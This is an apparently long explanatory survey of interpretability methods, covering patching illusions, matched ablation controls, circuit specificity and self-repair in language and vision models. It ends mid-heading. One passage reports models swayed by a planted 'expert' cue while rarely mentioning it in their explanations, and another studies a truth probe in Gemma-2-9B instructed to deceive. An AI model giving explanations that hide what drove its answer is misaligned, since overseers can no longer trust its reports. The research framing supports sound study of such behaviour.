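The MLP layer shares the residual stream with the heads that produce the effect, but does not contribute to the effect itself. Patching a single direction in the layer attributes almost half the effect to it, even though patching the whole layer attributes none. The layer maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected from its output.

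The third row shows the result of their test for the problem. Removing the disconnected part of the direction should make no difference if the direction is genuine, but here it eliminated most of the effect. A similar test on the residual-stream direction reduced the score only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, and that a patch that uses this variation reveals a fact about the network's geometry.

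Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, the part of the third value's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5, which keeps only 20% of the effect, so the value that carries the signal would look like an illusion by this test.

But the formula is for directions of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling the vector to (0, 0.894, 0.447) gives an output of exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger. The misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and that direction is the connected part of both. The tiny network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works, but in GPT-2 small the test did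 separate the two trained directions.

Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 small is stronger. The patch in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that the gap between two names can halve without changing the answer, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently supplies half of it matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The model's odds on this task also start at about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name, on average. Halving the gap would reduce them to roughly 6 to 1, so the effect isn't trivial.

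Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect in factual recall, where they trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained and tested on one pair will fit that pair but probably no others. Their objection is a good reason to train on many examples and test on new ones.

The two groups largely agree about where the signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and could change 70% of answers as intended through the residual stream, but only 4% through the MLP layer. The two groups disagree about whether a direction that works when patched is a discovery about the network or a product of the patch. Patching the whole MLP layer is more informative than patching a direction for finding which component is responsible in an ordinary run, because it inserts a value that the layer really takes. It could still miss two signals inside the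 layer that cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility, but think it unlikely that so many MLP layers would contain such pairs.

Patches can also be too narrow to detect a real signal. In the attention layer where the position signal mainly appears, Wu and colleagues trained a direction in each head separately, and none of these directions changed any answers as intended. Together, the two heads that earlier research had identified changed less than 20% of answers as intended. The patch worked well only when they combined the layer's heads.

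The table below lists the interventions roughly from bluntest to narrowest.

| Intervention | What it removes or changes | What it leaves intact | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing a block with the channel inside it | The block's own output and all signals that pass through it | Routes around the block | The output depends on the block or on something that passes through it |
| Zeroing a slice after the output projection | A mixture of all the heads in the layer | The rest of that mixture | None about a single head |
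| Zeroing one head before the projection | The head's whole output, including any constant part | The other heads' outputs in that layer | The output depends on the head, by an amount that unfamiliar values may inflate |
| Mean ablation of one head | The variation in the head's output | Its average over the reference inputs | The output depends on how the head's output varies |
| Optimal ablation of one head | All information about the current input | The least harmful constant | Losing the head's information costs about this much |
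| Activation patching, corrupting | The component's share of the difference between two prompts | What the prompts have in common | The component's value is necessary for this difference in the output |
| Activation patching, restoring | The same share, inserted into the corrupted run | The corruption everywhere else, except where the patch reaches | The value is sufficient to restore the behaviour, wherever the model computed it |
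| Path patching | The part of the difference that travels from a sender to a receiver | The sender's other routes | The sender affects the output through this receiver |
| Patching one direction | The difference along that direction | The rest of the component's value | Changing this direction can change the output, whether or not the model normally uses it |

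## Matched controls that separate lost content from general damage

Even a well-placed ablation both removes information and disturbs the layers that come afterwards. A fall in performance supports a claim about the information only if an equal disturbance that removes none of it does less harm, or harm of a different kind. Researchers test this by running a second intervention, the matched control, and subtracting:

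specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the matched control

Huang's random sets of heads were a control of this kind, matched in number and layer. Eftekharizadeh (2026) writes in *What Would Falsify It?* that a good control should carry nothing specific to the variable under study but match the real intervention in everything else that could affect the result. Since no control matches perfectly, the researcher should also measure and report the remaining differences.

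### Shuffled and sign-flipped perturbations

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, built such a control for MambaVision, a family of image classifiers. These networks process an image in four stages, and the last two contain blocks with "mixers" that move information between parts of the image. Some are attention mixers, and the others are Mamba mixers, which go through the parts in order and update a running state, with settings that depend on the input. MambaVision-T, the smallest model, has six of each kind. Within each of these stages, the Mamba mixers come before the attention mixers.

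Kousar and Zia ablated one mixer at a time by replacing its output x with the mean output x̄ over 256 images. This is the same as adding a perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the output. Their controls add a vector of the same length at the same place:

- The shuffled control adds Δ with its channels (the separate numbers in the vector) in a random order.
- The sign-flipped control adds Δ with the signs of a random half or so of its channels reversed.

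For example, if Δ is (3, 0, −4, 0), a shuffled version is (0, −4, 0, 3) and a sign-flipped version is (−3, 0, −4, 0). All three have length 5. Kousar and Zia used the same shuffle for every part of every image and averaged the results over ten shuffles per block.

They define the content effect of a block as

C = accuracy with the control − accuracy with the real ablation

in percentage points. A positive C means that the real ablation does more harm than an equally large disturbance in the same place.

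They used all 50,000 validation images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also tested two classifiers that use only attention, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that the method can detect content at all. The table gives some of the results.

| Block | Points lost, real ablation | Points lost, shuffled control | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, first attention mixer of the third stage | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
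| MambaVision-T, last attention mixer | 0.23 | 0.04 | +0.19 |
| DeiT-Small, first layer | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| DeiT-Small, second layer | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |

In MambaVision-T, the average content effect over the 12 blocks was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided before the main runs to treat anything within ±0.10 as equivalent to zero. Only the last attention mixer had a statistically significant individual effect, compared with seven of the 12 layers in DeiT-Small and eight of the 12 blocks in Swin-T. Where the real ablation was worse than the control, the difference reached 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T.

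The average alone would have been misleading because Swin-T's effects go in both directions and largely cancel, leaving an average of only +0.07, not far from MambaVision's. MambaVision's effects are also small partly because each of its blocks matters little on its own. MambaVision-T loses 0.34 points on average when one block is removed, compared with 1.66 for Swin-T and 2.10 for DeiT-Small, and a block whose removal lowers the score by 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1.

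Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated content effects relative to damage:

R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

where d is the accuracy that a block's ablation costs, v is the sampling variance of C, and the sums run over the blocks. R is 0 if the controls reproduce all the damage, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage itself. It was 0.20 for MambaVision-T, 0.42 and 0.25 for the two larger MambaVision models, 0.24 for Swin-T and 0.91 for DeiT-Small. By this measure MambaVision resembles Swin-T, and what sets it apart is mainly that it tolerates the loss of any one block.

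Position explains most of the ranking in MambaVision-T, because some places in the network are more sensitive to any disturbance. Perturbations about 0.19 times as large as the residual stream cause a loss of 0.58 points at one attention mixer and 0.08 at one Mamba mixer. The first attention mixer of the third stage receives the largest perturbation, and the shuffled control does at least as much harm there as ablation does. With only the ablation scores, this mixer would seem to be the most important block in the model. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether the sensitivity belongs to attention mixers or to their position, because the Mamba mixers always come first.

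The answer also depends on the measure. Nearly every block differed from its control in the log-probability of the right class. For the last attention mixer, the real ablation reduced accuracy more than the control did, but the control lowered the log-probability more. Kousar and Zia therefore looked at where the right class ranked among the 1,000 classes, which doesn't depend on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. The controls reproduced the changes in rank almost exactly. The differences in log-probability therefore seem to reflect the model's confidence rather than its evidence for one class over another.

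### Unnatural controls and outlier channels

A shuffled perturbation can be less natural than the ablation it is supposed to match. Some networks have outlier channels, a few coordinates with much larger values than the rest, and shuffling can move those values into channels whose values are normally small. This may be why the shuffled control lowered DeiT-Small's score by 10 points when applied to the first layer, while the real ablation lowered it by 1.4. If shuffling did extra harm in MambaVision too, it could hide a real content effect.

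The sign-flipped control avoids this problem because each channel keeps its magnitude. In MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same result, with an average content effect of −0.005 (90% interval −0.036 to +0.030). It is a weaker control because about half of its channels are identical to those of the real ablation.

As a further check, Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its output on another image, which is a value the block really produces. The 12 blocks ranked almost exactly as they had under the real ablation (rank correlation 0.96). The replacement did significantly more harm than the real ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. Kousar and Zia had expected more harm, because two random outputs differ from each other by about √2 times as much as one output differs from the mean.

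They also measured how unevenly the perturbations were spread over the channels. In the attention mixers of the third stage, the largest output channel was 5 to 9 times the median, but the largest perturbation channel was only about twice its median. The large output values must therefore be nearly constant across inputs, so mean ablation barely changes them, and its perturbation has no very large values for shuffling to move to other channels. Zero ablation would remove the large output values, so shuffling its perturbation would move very large values into ordinary channels. In five other blocks, the measured perturbation was concentrated in a few channels, and in four of these the shuffled control did more harm than the sign-flipped one.

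These controls match the size of the disturbance but not its effect on the length of the combined vector, which matters in shared channels. In the earlier normalization example, where A writes 3 and B writes 4, removing B shortens the combined vector and raises the reading of A from 0.6 to 1.0. A control that adds a vector of length 4 in a third direction lengthens the combined vector to √(9 + 16 + 16) ≈ 6.4 and lowers the reading to about 0.47. A researcher comparing the two would therefore attribute the difference to B's content, even though B affects the reading only through the combined vector's length.

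Kousar and Zia accept the general point. C includes every effect that depends on the direction of the removed signal, even one that arises only because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than to others. A large C therefore doesn't prove that the block's information was needed. If C is near zero, the ablation and the control could still do harm for different reasons, but then their losses would be unlikely to match in one block after another.

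### Removing groups of blocks

When Kousar and Zia ablated all the mixers of one kind together in MambaVision-T, the loss was larger than the sum of the losses from ablating each mixer separately. It was 3.67 times the sum for the six Mamba mixers and 6.96 times for the six attention mixers.

A control for a group has to match how the perturbations combine. Six perturbations of length 1 add up to length 6 if they all point the same way, but only to about √6 ≈ 2.4 if their directions are unrelated. Shuffling each block separately removes any alignment between the perturbations, which makes the control too mild. Kousar and Zia therefore also ran a version with one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage, which preserves the alignment.

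| Mixers disturbed together | Points lost, real ablation | Points lost, one shuffle per stage | Points lost, separate shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six Mamba mixers | 3.90 | 1.80 | 1.27 |
| All six attention mixers | 20.58 | 7.81 | 4.22 |

Even against the stricter control, the content effect was 2.10 points for the Mamba mixers and 12.77 for the attention mixers. In the larger models, it was 1.6 to 2.0 points for the Mamba mixers and 5.5 to 8.0 for the attention mixers. So the blocks carry content that the model depends on, although the single ablations in MambaVision-T showed almost none of it.

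Pairs of blocks show why the stricter control is necessary. For the four pairs that interacted most strongly, the loss from ablating both blocks exceeded the sum of the separate losses by 0.49 to 2.16 points. Shuffling the blocks separately produced almost no extra loss, which would suggest that all four pairs carry content jointly. Using one shuffle for both blocks produced an extra loss of 0.40 to 1.32 points, and the real ablation was still significantly worse for only one pair.

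### The protocol

Kousar and Zia turn their experience into a checklist:

1. Build the reference set from the kind of input under test, and recompute it if the input changes.
2. Compare the ablated model with the intact one on the same inputs.
3. Run a size-matched control with several shuffles, and a second kind of control.
4. Compare damage with perturbation size, to find positions that are sensitive to any disturbance.
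5. Average the content effects, test the average against a margin fixed in advance, and scale the effects by the damage.
6. Report accuracy, log-probability and rank.
7. Ablate groups and neighbouring pairs, with controls that keep the perturbations aligned.
8. To test a mechanism, freeze it in all blocks at once, and check on a task that needs the mechanism that the freezing works.

Several of these steps come from results that nearly misled them. The first block of Swin-T had a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle, but only +0.32 with ten. An average content effect of +0.23 points disappeared when they gave MambaVision-T larger images but kept the mean outputs from the smaller ones.

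The last step tests whether the model uses the Mamba mixers' ability to adjust their settings to the input. Fixing these settings at their averages in one mixer lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points. This could mean either that the model hardly uses the ability or that the method can't detect it. Kousar and Zia ran the same code on a small Mamba language model that had to repeat a random sequence, a task that requires the ability. Its copying accuracy fell from 19% to 0, so the method can detect when a model relies on the ability. In MambaVision-T, removing the settings' dependence on the image in all six mixers at once lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, about a fifth of what the mixers contribute together.

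The near-zero average in MambaVision-T may hold only for clean photographs. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to the images, ablating one of the early Mamba mixers lowered performance by 4.1 points more than its control did. They had only one trained copy of each model size, so they couldn't measure how much the effects vary between training runs.

### When a few components seem to carry an effect

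Ablation studies often report that a small share of components accounts for most of an effect. Eftekharizadeh examined this kind of evidence in a study of whether language models draw on the actual cause of an answer when they explain it.

Each prompt was a multiple-choice question that began by saying that a domain expert had chosen a wrong option. This cue made three models choose the named option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, two of the models mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time and the third 6.4% of the time. A model could still use the cue internally while explaining its answer without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence inside the models.

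In earlier work with a different type of cue, Eftekharizadeh tested 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, as it chose its answers. The top 24 recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the decision, 2.85 times as much as a random set of 24 with the same mix of layers and component types. The random set must therefore have recovered about 32%, although it contained only 5% of the components. Many components evidently matter for producing any answer, whether or not they carry the cue.

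For the explanations, the top components also did well on one subset of the questions, with a ratio of 2.42 to a random set. But Eftekharizadeh had set a power test in advance, to check whether the measurement could resolve such a difference at all. On a separate subset, two figures both had to reach 2.0:

| Figure | Required | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect divided by its spread | 2.0 | 0.57 |
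| Effect recovered by the top components divided by that of a matched random set | 2.0 | 1.85 |

The effect was only about half as large as its own spread, so a ranking of components could largely reflect noise.

A simple calculation shows why the separate subset matters. Suppose that all 476 scores are pure noise with a normal distribution, and that we rank the components by the size of their scores. The top 24 would then hold about 15% of the total, nearly three times their 5% share. Choosing the highest scores produces concentration by itself if the same data serve for choosing and for measuring. (Noise couldn't explain the result for decisions, where the top 24 recovered nearly the whole effect.)

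Concentration can also depend on how researchers measure the output. When Eftekharizadeh scored the decision over the full sequence instead of at one position, the ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

The patching results call for similar caution, because almost none of the patch's effect depended on which option the cue named. Inserting activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the explanation measure by 0.194, and inserting activations from a run in which the cue had named another option moved it by 0.189. After Eftekharizadeh corrected for prompt length, the difference between the two was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to +0.022.

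### Random directions and scrambled labels

Eftekharizadeh also trained a direction in each model's activations to predict which option the cue had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the direction accounted for about 95% of the variation between cues. Removing it shifted the model's next-word probabilities before the explanation 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. The effect was small but statistically clear, and larger than the effect of removing a random direction with the same statistical spread as the activations.

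Another control changed the conclusion. Eftekharizadeh trained a direction by the same procedure after scrambling the labels that record which option each cue named, so this direction should contain nothing about any particular option. Removing it still reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. This failed the rule set in advance, which required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%. The two edits were about equally large, so size doesn't explain the failure. The random direction alone would not have revealed the problem, because it doesn't include whatever the training procedure picks up regardless of the labels.

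Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model, did pass the test when Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation along the cue direction instead of removing it. But the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled-label direction, and about twelve times as large as the edit along the random direction. Eftekharizadeh reports this imbalance, which could explain the pass. The edits differed in size even though all the directions had length 1, because the size of an edit depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction.

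Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed tests only that causal use of the cue is "not established". The explanations may depend on the cue through components or directions that the study did not test.

### Another task's circuit as a control

Removing a random set of components is a weak control when some components matter for nearly every task. The highest-scoring components for any task will include these general ones, so removing the top scorers will do more harm than removing a random set. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether a circuit is specific to its task by comparing it with the circuits for other tasks.

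They studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, logical expressions, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the components and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these lists. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons. They scored components with two versions of attribution patching. EAP-IG averages the gradients over several steps, and RelP changes how gradients pass back through the network.

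They then measured three properties of each circuit:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's own top components that belong to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the accuracy lost by removing the circuit, minus the loss from removing a random set with the same number and types of components, as a share of the intact accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task by removing its own circuit, minus the average loss on the same task from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

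| Components and scoring method | Reuse (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks from EAP-IG easily pass the usual test, which compares them with random sets of components. Removing a circuit lowered accuracy more than removing a random set did, and the difference averaged 56% of the intact accuracy. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much harm. Someone who used only the random control could therefore have called a set of components the "addition circuit" even though removing it harms accuracy on the science questions about as much as removing the science circuit does. Mean ablation led to the same conclusion as zero ablation.

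The circuits overlap heavily, which explains much of this. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two tasks share, on average, 56% of the components that appear in either. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads attends mostly to the start-of-text marker.

A floor effect may also explain some of the missing specificity. Once removing one set of components has stopped a model from answering anything sensibly, removing a more relevant set can't lower its accuracy much further. Removing whole MLP blocks is more likely to damage a model this badly than removing scattered neurons.

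Not every task fits the pattern. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. Removing the neuron circuit for name completion didn't affect name completion at all.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred across examples. A neuron circuit therefore describes only a small part of what the model does on any one example. Li and Subramani found the same trade-off with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. Their tasks all had short answers, so longer or multi-step tasks might give different results.

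A component that fails the specificity test may still contribute to the task. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop general operations and reuse them for many tasks. An MLP block that turns words into a usable form would help the model do addition, but it would be a mistake to describe the block as part of how the model adds.

The "J-space" is a proposed example of such general use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a workspace of representations that a model can put into words. Once "France" is active there, for instance, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. According to *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, a summary posted on social media, Anthropic's model Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation after researchers blocked this workspace, but it lost its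 more advanced cognitive abilities.

Comparing tasks would not fairly test the J-space, since many tasks are supposed to use it. Some abilities survived its removal, which is evidence against general damage, but demanding tasks may be easier to disrupt. One could test this by removing an equally large part of the activations outside the J-space. If the model could still do the demanding tasks, it would be hard to attribute their loss without the J-space to the size of the removal alone. The sizes need to match because the summary describes the J-space patterns as smaller than the model's other representations.

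### A case where the effect localizes

Matched controls can also support a claim that a few components are responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe, a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to deceive and had it answer "True" or "False". A sparse autoencoder divided the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features.

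They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how strongly a small change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". They then removed the 16 features that ranked high both times and counted how many answers flipped.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| The 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
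| The 16 features closest to the probe direction | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Sixteen features reproduce two thirds of the effect of removing the whole direction. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removal did not simply break it.

The random features are a weak control because most features are inactive at any moment. Removing 16 random ones, the same number as in the real set, usually removes almost nothing. The features closest to the probe direction make a better comparison. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings, but flipped only about half as many answers. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain why removing the features high in both rankings flipped more answers.

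The selection method gives the features some advantage, because one of the rankings used the model's own answers. Tiwari and colleagues therefore ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing 28 features that were high in both rankings still flipped more answers than removing 28 that were high only in the probe ranking (12.2% versus 8.5%), though by a smaller margin.

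Another small set of features also matters besides these 16. It was chosen by how much each feature contributes to the probe's output, given how active the feature is, and it flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as the whole direction did.

It is less clear what the features represent. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". But the model had originally answered "True" on 710 of the statements, so there were only 90 "False" answers to change. About 12% of the original "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" ones, which is still lopsided but much less so than the raw counts.

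Accuracy fell from 40% to 33% after removing the features, so the model did not become more honest. The features might represent truth, or they might only raise the score of the word "True" whatever the statement says. Repeating the removal with other answer words, such as "Correct" and "Incorrect", or with two arbitrary letters whose meanings are swapped halfway through the test, would help distinguish these explanations.

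## Graded and joint removal, and the opposite error

Matched controls mainly guard against scores that are too high. Self-repair can make a component's score too low, because the remaining components partly compensate for its removal. Removing the component gradually, or together with others, often reveals this compensation.

### Self-repair

The researchers who found the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small noticed the problem in 2022. Three attention heads, the "name movers", copy the right name to the output. When the researchers removed them, other heads, which they called backup heads, did much of the copying instead. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the gap between the scores for the right and wrong names.

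| | Intact model | Without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Gap between the names | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The name movers directly contribute 2.52 to the gap, but removing them reduces it by only 0.28. About half of the compensation comes from the backup heads, and the rest comes from the other 133 heads, which together reduced the gap in the intact model but no longer do so after the removal. The heads' contributions don't add up to the gap because other parts of the model contribute too.

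McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct effect by passing its output straight through the unembedding to see how much it added to the score of the model's preferred next word. They measured its total effect by replacing that output with its value from other prompts and running the rest of the model. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes input that later layers use, but it was smaller for most layers and prompts.

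In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the word was gone. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so ablating a layer that directly adds 10 points would lower the score by only about 3.

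The 2022 researchers suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They guess that training sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

They also ask which component is responsible for the output, the layer that acts in the intact model or the components that compensate after its removal. In the intact model, it is surely the layer. A total effect of 3 still correctly measures how much the output depends on the layer, but it understates what the layer normally does.

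### Compensation as a fixed response

"Self-repair" suggests that the remaining components detect a failure and respond to it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that they do what they always do. Suppose a core component adds 10 points directly, and a later component subtracts 40% of whatever the core adds. Compare this with a core whose backup stays off until the signal has gone. (The numbers are invented.)

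| Core's signal | Core with a component that opposes it | Core with a backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Half | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| None | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

Both networks lose 6 points under complete removal, 4 fewer than the core's direct contribution, so both look like cases of self-repair. At half strength, the first network loses 3 points and the second loses 5, so intermediate amounts of removal can distinguish them.

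The researchers tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether a statement was true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. One or two neurons in each model, the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. If a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner, with the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2, the researchers set it to

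m + λ(a − a′)/2

The dose λ is 1 in the intact model. At 0 the neuron carries no information about which statement is true, and at −1 it has its partner's value.

At each dose they measured how much a later direction r (a neuron or a similar small unit) supported the right verdict. They replaced r's value with the one it took on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how far the verdict weakened. Between −1 and 1, this contribution was close to a straight line:

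E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The term own_r is what r contributes when the core carries no information, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core. As the core's signal weakens, a direction with a negative γ_r, called a counterweight, contributes more to the right verdict, and one with a positive γ_r, called a relay, contributes less.

The researchers examined 81 directions that the core could influence, chosen from the model's weights because they promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. In 68 of them, γ_r was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the core's signal weakened and then reversed. To test the straight line, the researchers fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the results at ½ and −½. The median error was 9% of each direction's range, and the predictions explained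 65 to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence for an exact straight line. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where many smooth curves would fit nearly as well, and beyond −1 the response levelled off. The claim that the response is "fixed" is also weaker than it sounds, because a network with frozen weights always applies the same function. The new finding is that this function is roughly linear and already at work in the intact model. The experiment covered only one task, and the ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the researchers selected the directions.

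Gong and colleagues' results also support the idea. They reduced the output of the three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much the model then relied on the backup heads. The loss from ablating a backup head rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, seven of the ten testable heads in the same circuit followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. A counterweight is defined by its slope, so a backup head that already helps a little, and helps more as the name movers weaken, also counts as one.

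### Standard ablations as uncontrolled doses

The same formula gives the dose of an ordinary ablation. Replacing the core's value with v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − m)/(a − a′)

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so m is 4. On the true statement, zeroing the neuron gives a dose of 2(0 − 4)/(5 − 3) = −4, which reverses the signal and makes it four times as strong. On the false statement, the dose is 2(0 − 4)/(3 − 5) = +4, which makes the signal four times as strong without reversing it. Zeroing therefore doesn't remove the neuron's signal on either statement. If the two values were 1 and −1, zeroing would give a dose of 0.

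Replacing the value with its mean over equal numbers of true and false statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but not necessarily for each pair. If a pair's two values are close together, even a small distance between the mean and their midpoint produces a large dose. The size of the apparent compensation therefore depends partly on the neuron's values and on the prompts.

### Components that only react

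Researchers usually look for compensating components by ablating one component and listing whatever else changed. A component on that list may have taken over the ablated component's work. It may instead have been counteracting the ablated component and now have nothing to counteract, or it may have changed only because the two share a channel.

In the earlier normalization example, removing B raises the reading of A, so A would look like a backup for B even though A writes the same amount either way. To exclude such cases, Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalization scale fixed at its value in the intact model. The documented backup heads kept about 80% of their increase, while the average change in the other heads fell from about zero to below zero. Rescaling therefore explains a modest part of the backups' response and also inflated the other heads' scores. In the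 true-or-false experiment, it explained at most 4.5% of the response where the researchers checked.

Counterweights need a different test, because only own_r measures information about the statement that reaches r by a route other than the core. A direction whose own_r is near zero only responds to the core. A researcher who saw its contribution rise after an ablation might mistake it for a second place where the model works out what is true.

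### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues look for components that take over from others by comparing what a component does before and after the failure. They start with a primary set that the researcher already suspects, here the three name movers.

1. Ablate one other head in the intact model and measure how much the model's next-word scores change.
2. Remove the primary set, ablate the same head as well, and measure the additional change.
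3. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

A head gets a high score if it matters only after the primary set is removed, and a score near zero if it matters equally in both conditions, however important it is.

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the eight documented backups among the 141 remaining heads. It placed a backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% for single ablation and 66.5% for the best attribution method, both on the intact model. Using only step 2 gave 75.8%, so most of the improvement comes from the subtraction. When they instead removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, with similar damage, the ranking placed a documented backup above another head only about 40% of the time. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

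Earlier researchers had identified the backups by removing the name movers, which gives this kind of method an advantage. Gong and colleagues therefore chose another reference set of five heads based only on how the heads behave in the intact model. The method did as well on these (98.3%), while single ablation did worse than guessing (44.4%).

Removing the name movers and the backups one head at a time causes a total drop of 0.67 points, but removing all eleven together causes a drop of 1.30. Adding up the single ablations would therefore miss about half of the heads' joint effect.

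Gong and colleagues checked selections of heads in two ways by how much damage they did, and found that the most damaging selection was not the most accurate. In the first test, they removed the name movers and held eight selected heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't compensate. In the second, they removed the name movers and the eight heads together, then measured how far the result was from removing the name movers and the eight documented backups.

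| How the eight heads were selected | Documented backups among them | Loss when held at normal outputs | Distance from removing the real backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The documented backups | 8 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Activity that rises and falls with the name movers' | 3 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| Best attribution method on the intact model | 0 | 1.36 | 2.70 |
| At random | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 1.24 |

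The attribution method selected none of the real backups, yet removing the eight heads it did select, together with the name movers, reduced accuracy to 18%. Removing the real backups with the name movers instead reduced it to 71%. A head can be necessary for the task without being a backup, for example because it identifies which name occurs twice. Removing such heads destroys the behaviour for a reason unrelated to whether they are backups.

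By the same test, Conditional Co-Ablation is less accurate than its ranking suggests. Four of its top eight heads are not documented backups, and its distance of 0.99 is only somewhat better than the 1.24 for random heads. Some of those four may be real backups that earlier researchers missed.

The evidence from eight other models is weaker too. Gong and colleagues had no documented backups for these models, so they measured how much performance fell when they removed the selected heads along with the primary set. Removing their selected heads did more damage than removing random heads in every model. But removing heads chosen by an attribution method that used only the intact model did slightly more damage on average, and their results for GPT-2 small show why damage is a poor measure of a method's accuracy.

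### Two sets of heads with almost no overlap

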